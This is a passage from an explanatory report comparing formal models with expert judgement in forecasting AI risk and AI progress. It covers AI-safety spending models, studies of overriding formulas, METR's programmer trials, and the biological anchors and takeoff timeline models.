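The main reply is that the risk may not stay constant. Humanity could be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which extinction becomes very unlikely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) argues that this possibility deserves some real weight, and that even a low probability of it leaves prevention enormously valuable. If there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to almost nothing after this century, Bostrom's reduction saves about a million lives in expectation. The 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% adds only about 40 lives.

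Thorstad agrees that if today's risk is high, a lasting fall in risk is the only clearly viable way to keep the astronomical values, but he doubts that it will happen. If the chance of lasting safety is 1%, this is an ordinary disagreement about what would make humanity safe and keep it safe. But even a one in a million chance would add 100 expected lives, more than twice as many as the constant-risk case. Relying on a chance that small lets an unlikely scenario determine the result, so the disagreement is again about recklessness.

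### Whether the case needs tiny probabilities

Someone who would never pay the mugger can still favour spending on AI safety. EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* compares work on risks like those from AI to voting, where one person rarely changes the result but many people together do. If 10,000 donors each lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point. But the chance that anyone gets anything from the mugger stays at about one in a trillion even if 10,000 people pay.

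The case can also be made without counting people who might live millions of years from now. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, a one-in-ten-thousand reduction in the chance that all of the roughly 330 million Americans die is worth about $330 billion. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't use the argument from the far future, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

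This reply avoids the moral dispute but depends heavily on how much a given amount of money would lower the risk, which nobody knows. If the spending has no effect, a 5% chance of catastrophe is no reason to spend anything.

### How much to spend on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tries to calculate the right amount. Jones imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption and making AI safer. In the model, AI may kill everyone at the end of a period of years, and spending on safety during that period lowers the risk, with diminishing returns. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption.

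In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% and the period is ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, and gives no weight to future generations. With these inputs, he finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year. In 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, mainly those where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

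Jones called his numbers "really shockingly large" in a Stanford article by Gilson (2026), but he stood by the reasoning. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to someone whose life is worth $10 million, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

But the 15.8% fails a simple check. Spending that share of income for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years of income, or about $88,000 per person at the consumption level Jones uses. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, the reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, far less than it costs.

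The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but the cost of safety as a share of a whole ten-year period. In his main case, this makes spending on safety look ten times as worthwhile as it is. When both are measured in years, the first dollar spent on safety returns about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over the decade passes about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the best share is about 8% of GDP, and at 10% it is the original 15.8%. Jones also tries giving some weight to future generations, which triples the value at stake and, with the corrected units, raises the best share in the 1% case to about 3%.

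So the surprise came largely from the model's structure, and the right response was to check the equations before arguing about the value of life. The remaining questions are mostly factual. The least certain inputs are the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it, since nobody has measured how much risk a year's GDP would remove. In Jones's main case, the first 1% of a year's GDP removes only 0.7% of the removable risk. If cheap and effective measures exist, the first few billion dollars could do much more. For example, if $30 billion removed a tenth of the removable risk, that reduction would be worth about $1.6 trillion to Americans. Jones may therefore be right that society spends too little on AI safety, even though his main case doesn't support 15.8%.

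### How much to invest in building AI

The optimal investment in Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, is even larger, but it goes toward building AI rather than making it safe. In the model, investment pays for more computation and better algorithms, which let AI do more of the tasks that people now do. This raises output, and some of the extra output goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime.

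*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the optimal investment in AI for 2025, according to its model, was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The five largest cloud computing companies spent about $380 billion on capital investments that year, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. The model's figure is so high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could do much of their work. If full automation were worth that much each year, bringing it forward by six months would roughly pay for the $25 trillion.

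The model's builders did not recommend spending this amount. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, they called a similar figure, about 20% of world output, unrealistic. They attributed such results to the model's limitations, including its assumption that AI without a body can replace people in every task, when many tasks would also need robots. They told readers to treat the results as a qualitative picture of how AI and the economy might interact, not as precise predictions. Epoch AI's documentation for the model adds that the software can fail to find the true optimum, so users who get an unintuitive result should change the inputs slightly and see whether the result changes sharply.

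That test can catch a numerical error but not a missing cause. Potlogea and Ho looked for missing causes by adding possible ones to the model. They first allowed for AI companies capturing only part of the value of their research, which barely changed the initial investment. They then added a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together, the two changes lowered investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above what companies spend. They considered other explanations, such as expected taxes and regulation, but could not identify the main one. They also worried that adding obstacles until the result looked reasonable would only fit the model to their own expectations.

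They still concluded that the result is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they added that one has to weigh this against the harm AI might do. The result justifies only a small change of view. All the versions of the model they tried share the same basic structure, so their estimates could all be too high for the same reason, and investors may know of obstacles that the model leaves out.

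The $25 trillion is what an ideal planner would invest, not a forecast of what companies will do, so low actual spending doesn't refute it. Some of the model's other results are easier to test. With its default settings, the model predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

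## Experiments and field studies on overriding a formula

Potlogea and Ho used their own judgement to reject their model's growth forecast for 2027. Researchers in other fields have tested for about a century whether people improve a formula's forecasts by replacing or adjusting them. People usually don't, but some kinds of override help a good deal.

### Formulas against experts

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether a man had held a job. He gave each man a point for every fact in his favour. As Recht recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did. Burgess also compared his predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions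 that a man was unlikely to violate parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the psychiatrists and 86% for the points system. Predictions that a man was likely to violate it were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists and 51% for the points system. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess made a prediction for everyone.

By 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl had found about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with a formula's. According to Grove and Meehl, the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove and colleagues, analysed 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 46% of the studies, experts did substantially better in 6%, and the rest were close to ties. Under other analyses of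 the data, experts did substantially better in as many as 16%. Grove and Meehl thought the experts' few wins were due to chance and to experts having more information than the formula.

Doctors diagnosing patients seem to do better than this. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that such rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgement. The rules that missed fewer cases of a disease generally raised more false alarms, and vice versa. Doctors may do well because they can examine the patient and notice things the rule doesn't include.

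Recht argues that formulas beat human judgment "almost by definition" when both have the same data and researchers score them on averages. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. A forecaster gives each a probability of reoffending, and the penalty is the square of the error. Forecasting 30% for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.21, and any other single figure gives a higher one. A forecaster who says 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, on a hunch unrelated to who reoffends, gets 0.25. The best possible forecast is the group's reoffending rate, which a formula can estimate by counting past cases.

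This proof depends on a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a future that resembles the past. Recht says that if new cases are completely unlike the old ones, neither the formula nor the expert can predict their outcomes.

### Why crude formulas do well

A formula can beat an expert without being well fitted. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined formulas that put all factors on a common scale and add them with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between predictions and results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column is for formulas with weights that researchers fitted to some past cases and tested on others.

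| What people predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (29 psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades (80 judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (41 judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in all four rows and the fitted weights in three. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. Dawes advises having 15 or 20 cases for each factor before trusting fitted weights over equal ones.

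Dawes found that averages hid hardly any outstanding judges. In one study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and were right 74% of the time on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave the right answer for 80% of the firms, and only nine officers did better.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to look at but poor at combining it. In another study, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features, and then rated how severe each case was. The ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival. People are also inconsistent. When researchers built a formula that imitated how a particular judge weighed the evidence, it usually predicted better than that judge, because it applied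 the same weights every time.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave a famous example of when to override a formula. A professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula predicts that he will go this Friday. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, which omits this decisive fact because broken legs are too rare to appear in its data.

People often think they have spotted a broken leg when they haven't. Suppose the formula is right 90% of the time on ordinary Fridays. Spotting a real broken leg turns a wrong forecast into a right one. But if a person overrides the formula because the professor looked tired, and tiredness makes no difference, the chance of being right falls from 90% to 10%. Each such mistake loses 0.8 correct forecasts on average, so overriding improves accuracy only if at least 44% of the overrides rest on real broken legs. If the formula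 is right only 60% of the time, each mistake loses just 0.2, and the required share drops to 17%. People should therefore be much more willing to override a weak formula than a strong one.

Meehl accepted that experts can notice decisive facts. He thought they should keep count of how often they are right when they say "this one is different", and that others should ignore their exceptions if the formula would have done better on those cases.

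### Adjusting sales forecasts

Many companies run this kind of test unintentionally when staff adjust software forecasts of each product's sales for the next month and later see how much was sold. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

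An earlier paper on the same companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the errors for the three that made medicines, food and household products:

| Adjustment | Median error before | Median error after | Mean error before | Mean error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 46.9% | 26.6% |

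Downward adjustments reduced both the median and the mean error. Upward ones slightly reduced the median error but greatly increased the mean, which suggests that many were reasonable and some were far too high. Large adjustments, those above the company's median size, were in the right direction more often than small ones (74% versus 55% for upward adjustments, and 79% versus 63% for downward ones).

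Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, think that large adjustments do better because they take some courage. A manager who doubles a forecast will have to explain it if sales stay flat, so managers tend to do this only when they have reliable information about something the software can't know, such as a coming promotion (a "broken leg" case). Many small adjustments looked more like forecasters trying to show they were doing their job. The food company's staff changed 91% of the software's forecasts. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings adjust more of the early items, then get tired and accept the rest.

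Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the poor upward adjustments, since staff expected too much from promotions and price cuts. Adjustments at the three manufacturers lowered the mean error by 3.6 percentage points, and they write that banning the upward ones would have raised the gain to over 20 points. The larger figure appears to cover only the downward-adjusted forecasts. Averaged over all the forecasts that staff adjusted, the gain would be about 9 points, still more than twice what the companies achieved.

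At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the mean error from 32% to 65%. But the staff were often estimating how much stock would be enough to avoid running out, which is more than the shop expects to sell, and they called both figures "forecasts". Before deciding whether a person or a formula is wrong, it is worth checking that both are estimating the same quantity.

Newer evidence is no more favourable to human judgement. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products.

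### Overriding a hiring test

Sales planners often know about a promotion in advance, and managers who interview job applicants may also feel they know something a test has missed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a computerized test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they liked.

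Staff turnover was high in these jobs, so the study measured success mainly by how long people stayed. New hires stayed about 15% longer after the test came in. Some managers often made exceptions, for instance by hiring an applicant the test rated yellow when one rated green was available. Their hires left sooner than those of managers who followed the test, but should have stayed longer if the exceptions had been based on relevant facts the test missed.

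These managers might have had worse applicants to choose from, so the study compared managers with similar pools of applicants. It also found that green applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month stayed longer than the yellow applicants the manager had preferred to them. Managers could have been looking for something other than how long a worker would stay, such as speed, but where data on output were available, the study found no sign that exceptions made workers more productive.

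Some managers may have had good reasons for a few of their exceptions, but they made so many others that their hires did worse overall.

### Giving up on a formula after it errs

Dawes describes a hospital that tried a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis. The formula had outperformed every psychologist who had competed with it, but the hospital stopped using it because it made "obvious errors".

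In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether seeing a formula's record affects people's willingness to use it. In some of their experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do, using information from the students' applications. Some participants first saw how a statistical formula's predictions compared with the results, while others saw only their own record or no record at all. They then chose whether to earn a bonus based on the formula's next predictions or their own. Those who had seen the formula's record were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform them. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, reduced their confidence in themselves much less.

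In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues let people change the formula's forecasts slightly. Many more then chose to use the formula, and it made little difference whether they could move a forecast by ten points or only two. People who could adjust the forecasts also earned more than those who had to use the formula unchanged or not at all, because most of the latter group's errors came from rejecting it. Small adjustments rarely improve a forecast, but allowing them can stop people from rejecting a good formula.

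An error should lower confidence in a formula as much as the same error would lower confidence in a person, and the choice between them should depend on which errs less.

### Programmers' intuitions about AI

In 2025 METR ran a trial that tested experts' intuition about AI, though it involved no formula to override. The trial compared what programmers believed about AI coding tools with what METR measured. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. On those tasks, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from early 2025.

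Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Economists METR asked expected 39%, and machine learning researchers 38%. But tasks took 19% longer on average with AI (95% confidence interval: about 2% to 39% longer). Afterward, the programmers still believed that AI had shortened their tasks by 20%.

These experts were judging their own work on projects they knew well, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. One likely reason is that they lacked the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. A programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent less time writing code and more time writing instructions, waiting and checking the results, which may feel easier even when it takes longer.

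The result applies to sixteen people who knew their projects unusually well and used the tools of early 2025. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits an estimated 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR warned that these figures were unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some programmers refused to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tasks without AI. Suppose a programmer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the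 rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the programmer submits only the tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial finds no saving.

METR concluded that the real speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and began to redesign the experiment. Its conclusion is plausible, but it assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gave reason to doubt that. Programmers may also hold back tasks that are more tedious, but not slower, without AI. Models have improved greatly since the trials, so neither trial measures how much AI speeds up programming now.

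### What carries over to AI risk

Researchers built most of the formulas that beat experts by fitting them to many past cases, then scored them on new ones. There are no past cases of AI catastrophe to fit or score a model on, so the record of formulas in parole and medicine doesn't show that a model of AI catastrophe will beat an expert's intuition.

Dawes's equal weights only partly get around this problem. They don't require past outcomes, and he recommends them for cases where nobody can measure the result, as long as people know which factors matter and in which direction. But his evidence consists of correlations, which show how well a formula ranks cases. Doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. An equal-weight score might help a regulator decide which of ten AI systems to inspect first, but it couldn't show whether the risk from any of them is 1% or 30%.

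Crude weights also do more harm in models that compound growth than in Dawes's weighted sums, which barely change when the weights are somewhat wrong. In the toy model of AI arrival, a wrong growth rate can move the predicted date by more than a decade.

The finding that people combine evidence inconsistently applies better to AI risk, because it concerns people rather than any particular formula. An AI researcher may know which factors matter, such as computing power, better algorithms and the difficulty of control, and still weigh them differently from one day to the next. Combining the factors by a fixed rule removes that inconsistency, though the rule may be wrong.

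The studies of overrides also suggest asking anyone who rejects an AI risk model's output what they know that the model left out. The useful adjustments to sales forecasts were mostly those where staff knew of a particular event that the software had not included. A forecaster who knows that a planned data centre has lost its power supply may have similar information. One who moves a date by two years because it feels too early is more like the planners who adjusted nearly everything. The planners' large adjustments did well because of the information behind them, so size alone does not make an override more trustworthy.

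The bar for overriding an AI risk model should be lower than for a well-tested formula. If a formula is right 90% of the time, nearly half of the overrides must rest on decisive facts for overriding to break even, compared with about a sixth if it is right 60% of the time. Nobody knows how often models of AI catastrophe are right. For forecasts that can be checked within months, such as next year's time horizons, people can follow Meehl's advice and record both the model's figure and their own.

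METR's first trial also matters for model inputs. Takeoff models need a figure for how much AI speeds up research, and asking programmers is an easy way to get one. The programmers in that trial believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was 0.84 times their speed without AI. A modeller who relied on their answers would have built the error into every later step, and probably would not have noticed it by checking the output against the same programmers' intuition.

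## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI catastrophe, but people have been forecasting AI progress since the 1980s, some by calculation and some by judgement. Enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare the two methods.

### Early forecasts from computing power

Moravec based his 1988 forecast of human-level AI on computer speed alone, and in 1999 he moved the date from 2010 to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach and predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s.

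The AI Futures Project thinks this approach has a surprisingly good record, because its forecasts compare well with what most people at the time would probably have said. But the evidence is thin. Moravec's first date was wrong, and he later moved it by thirty years without changing his basic method, so the answer depended heavily on his inputs. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, his first date will have been 20 years too early and his second 10 years too late.

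People also remember Kurzweil and Legg partly because their dates now look reasonable. Others may have done similar arithmetic, got 1995 or 2150, and been forgotten. A fair test would need a list of forecasts compiled before anyone knew which would look good.

### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her report was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

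Moravec had asked when a computer would run as fast as a brain, whereas Cotra asked when someone could afford the computation to train an AI as capable as a brain. She measured computation in arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ of them. Her target was a "transformative model", a single AI whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

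Nobody knew how much computation such a model would need. The human brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computation had gone into producing it. Epoch AI explains the six answers she considered, which she called biological anchors:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much as one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
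| Short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

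Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

The horizon in this table is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the AI made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a company. This horizon is a property of training, unlike the time horizon that METR measures. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time.

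She then estimated when a developer could afford each requirement. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

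Combining these estimates gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### How one input moved the date

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander found that much of Cotra's report had held up. AI had improved largely because companies trained it with more computation, and her forecasts of both spending and prices were close. But she had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year rather than the 1.3 times she had assumed.

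From GPT-3's 10²³ operations to 10³⁵, a little above the medium-horizon anchor, is twelve powers of ten. The formula from the toy model of AI arrival, log R / log g, shows how much each correction matters:

| Yearly growth in computation | Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Years to grow by twelve powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8x (expected) | 1.3x (expected) | 3.6x | 22 |
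| 3.6x (observed) | 1.3x (expected) | 4.7x | 18 |
| 2.8x (expected) | 3.0x (observed) | 8.4x | 13 |
| 3.6x (observed) | 3.0x (observed) | 10.7x | 12 |

Correcting only the assumption about algorithms removes about nine of the ten years. Twenty-two years from 2020 is 2042, still earlier than Cotra's median, but she also expected growth to slow. After 2025, her assumptions about algorithms, prices and spending combine to give only about 2.4-fold growth a year. With annual growth of 3.6-fold until 2025 and 2.4-fold afterwards, the twelve powers of ten take until about 2049.

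Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition systems released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the 2012 system. The computation needed halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra thought this was probably too fast for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, so she used a slower rate. Later research found that measured progress can differ about tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task, and progress at the frontier of AI was much faster.

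Cotra's adjustment was an override inside the model, and it made the forecast worse. If she had used 1.7, the 22 years in the first row would have been 18. Karnofsky, who worked with her at Open Philanthropy, wrote that they both tended to adjust towards later dates because they felt the burden of proof was on anyone predicting early ones. That may be a sensible way to decide what to publish, but it biases a forecast.

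She acknowledged this weakness, saying that she had spent less time on algorithms than on the model's other three main components. She considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty, but at the growth rate that actually occurred, the gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors amounts to only about five years.

These comparisons test how fast effective compute grew, but not how much transformative AI needs. On that question, Alexander says the anchors match intuitions about how far AI still has to go. The lifetime anchor can already be tested roughly. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, it passed that anchor's 10²⁸ operations in about 2025, and nothing like a second Industrial Revolution has followed. At the same rate, it would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2029.

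### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's model left out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Tom Davidson added this in his 2023 model, which divides the economy into tasks and assumes that AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. Algorithms and chips improve faster when AI takes over research tasks, and companies invest more as AI becomes more useful. In his central estimate, an AI that can do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that can do 20% of them.

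According to Astral Codex Ten, the feedback shortens that period to about three years, with clearly superhuman AI less than a year later. The feedback also moves full automation up to between 2040 and 2043, depending on the version of the model, which is about ten years earlier than Cotra's median.

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with newer figures, which moved its date from 2040 to about 2030. Alexander attributes the change to Epoch AI's measurements of faster growth, but these explain only about half of it, since by themselves they moved the date to late 2034.

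Crox also lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations. He reasoned that systems in late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, so full automation had to be closer than Davidson thought. This change alone would have moved the date to 2032, though Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% figure was hard to support with data. His scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035. The earliest, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, has turned out to be too fast.

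The new date also matches what many people in AI now expect, but that is only weak confirmation, because the 2024 systems that led Crox to choose 2.5% were among those that had already made other people expect AI sooner.

### The critics of biological anchors

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's method and expected AI much sooner. He argued that evolution and human researchers produce intelligence in such different ways that the amount of computation one needs is a poor guide to how much the other needs. He also expected someone to invent a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant.

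Yudkowsky was probably right that 2050 was too late, but his reason has held up less well. Alexander argues that the kind of invention Yudkowsky expected has not appeared and that AI has mostly improved along measurable trends. The main exception since 2020 came around 2024, when developers began letting models use extra computation to reason before answering. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders consider this the kind of change he meant. Alexander thinks it was too small to explain Cotra's error, and she wasn't forecasting the quantity it affected.

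Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come early whether or not researchers invented a new method. Either existing methods would work quickly, or they would take until the 2050s and researchers would probably find a better one before then. This was a good reason to choose an earlier date than the model's, although it didn't establish how much earlier.

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that Cotra's report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation, would continue. That assumption has caused little trouble so far. He also remarked in passing that Cotra's forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers. He was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly researched numbers, but the algorithm forecast turned out to matter more than the assumption about Moore's law.

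Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closest among the critics. He predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, although he had two more years of data. He also said that the model was overconfident because it used single values for prices and algorithms instead of ranges. In the table above, letting the gain from algorithms vary between 1.2-fold and 3-fold would have given a wait of anywhere from 13 to 23 years. Cotra's model instead gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

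Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended the method while accepting most of the specific criticisms. The evolution anchor shows why a bound can be useful. If people could one day repeat all the computation evolution used, it would be surprising if they still couldn't build human-level AI. AI that arrives early doesn't contradict an upper limit, but an upper limit also gives no reason to expect AI in 2050 rather than 2030. Many readers nonetheless took the median as a forecast.

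One forecaster who put his own guesses into Cotra's spreadsheet got a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, the intuition must have come before the numbers. The forecaster answered that playing with the model had changed his intuition. Both can happen, and forecasters can tell which did by writing down their parameters and the date they expect before they run the model.

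The forecast date may also have affected funding. Yudkowsky (2025) charges in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy's funding decisions followed Cotra's 30-year median and Carlsmith's roughly 5% risk. A researcher whose group the foundation had funded said its views in 2020 were roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin from AI, but he doubted that these views had much effect on its grants for technical research. He said people usually plan for early arrival anyway, because that is where their work can make the most difference. He considered biological anchors a poor way to predict AI timelines, but better than any other. He attributed the late date mainly to the forecast leaving out how AI would speed up research, but Alexander's figures point to algorithms, which improved quickly before AI was doing much of the research.

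### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to predict events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to be settled. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and when it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts gave to the actual outcomes.

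| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes are closely related, because general progress in AI raises every score, so it is fairer to treat them as one large surprise than as four. If they were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four happening.

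The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured about 0.01 million. They therefore weren't sceptical of all new technology.

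Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

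This gives limited support to the AI Futures Project's view that extending trends beats intuition alone. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change would have done badly on the AI tests. There is also no trend to extend for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Surveys of AI researchers

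Researchers' answers about human-level AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Others estimated when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

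An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. A 69-year gap between the two forecasts makes little sense unless the respondents understood the two questions very differently. Answers also depended on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or by what year it would reach a given probability.

Even a single date from such a survey comes from a kind of model. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a continuous curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement.

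In the 2022 edition of the same survey, the date for all tasks was 2060, a little later than Cotra's median of 2052 from two years earlier. In the 2023 edition it was 2047, again later than the date from Davidson's model. The definitions differ, but on this rough comparison the two models were slightly closer than the surveys to the dates people now expect. Other models were much further away, and in Epoch AI's comparison the date from explicit models was more than 40 years later than the date from judgement. With so few models, the result depends on which ones are counted. Cotra's and Davidson's models also share the same basic structure, so they don't count as two independent successes.

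### Forecasts scored in 2026

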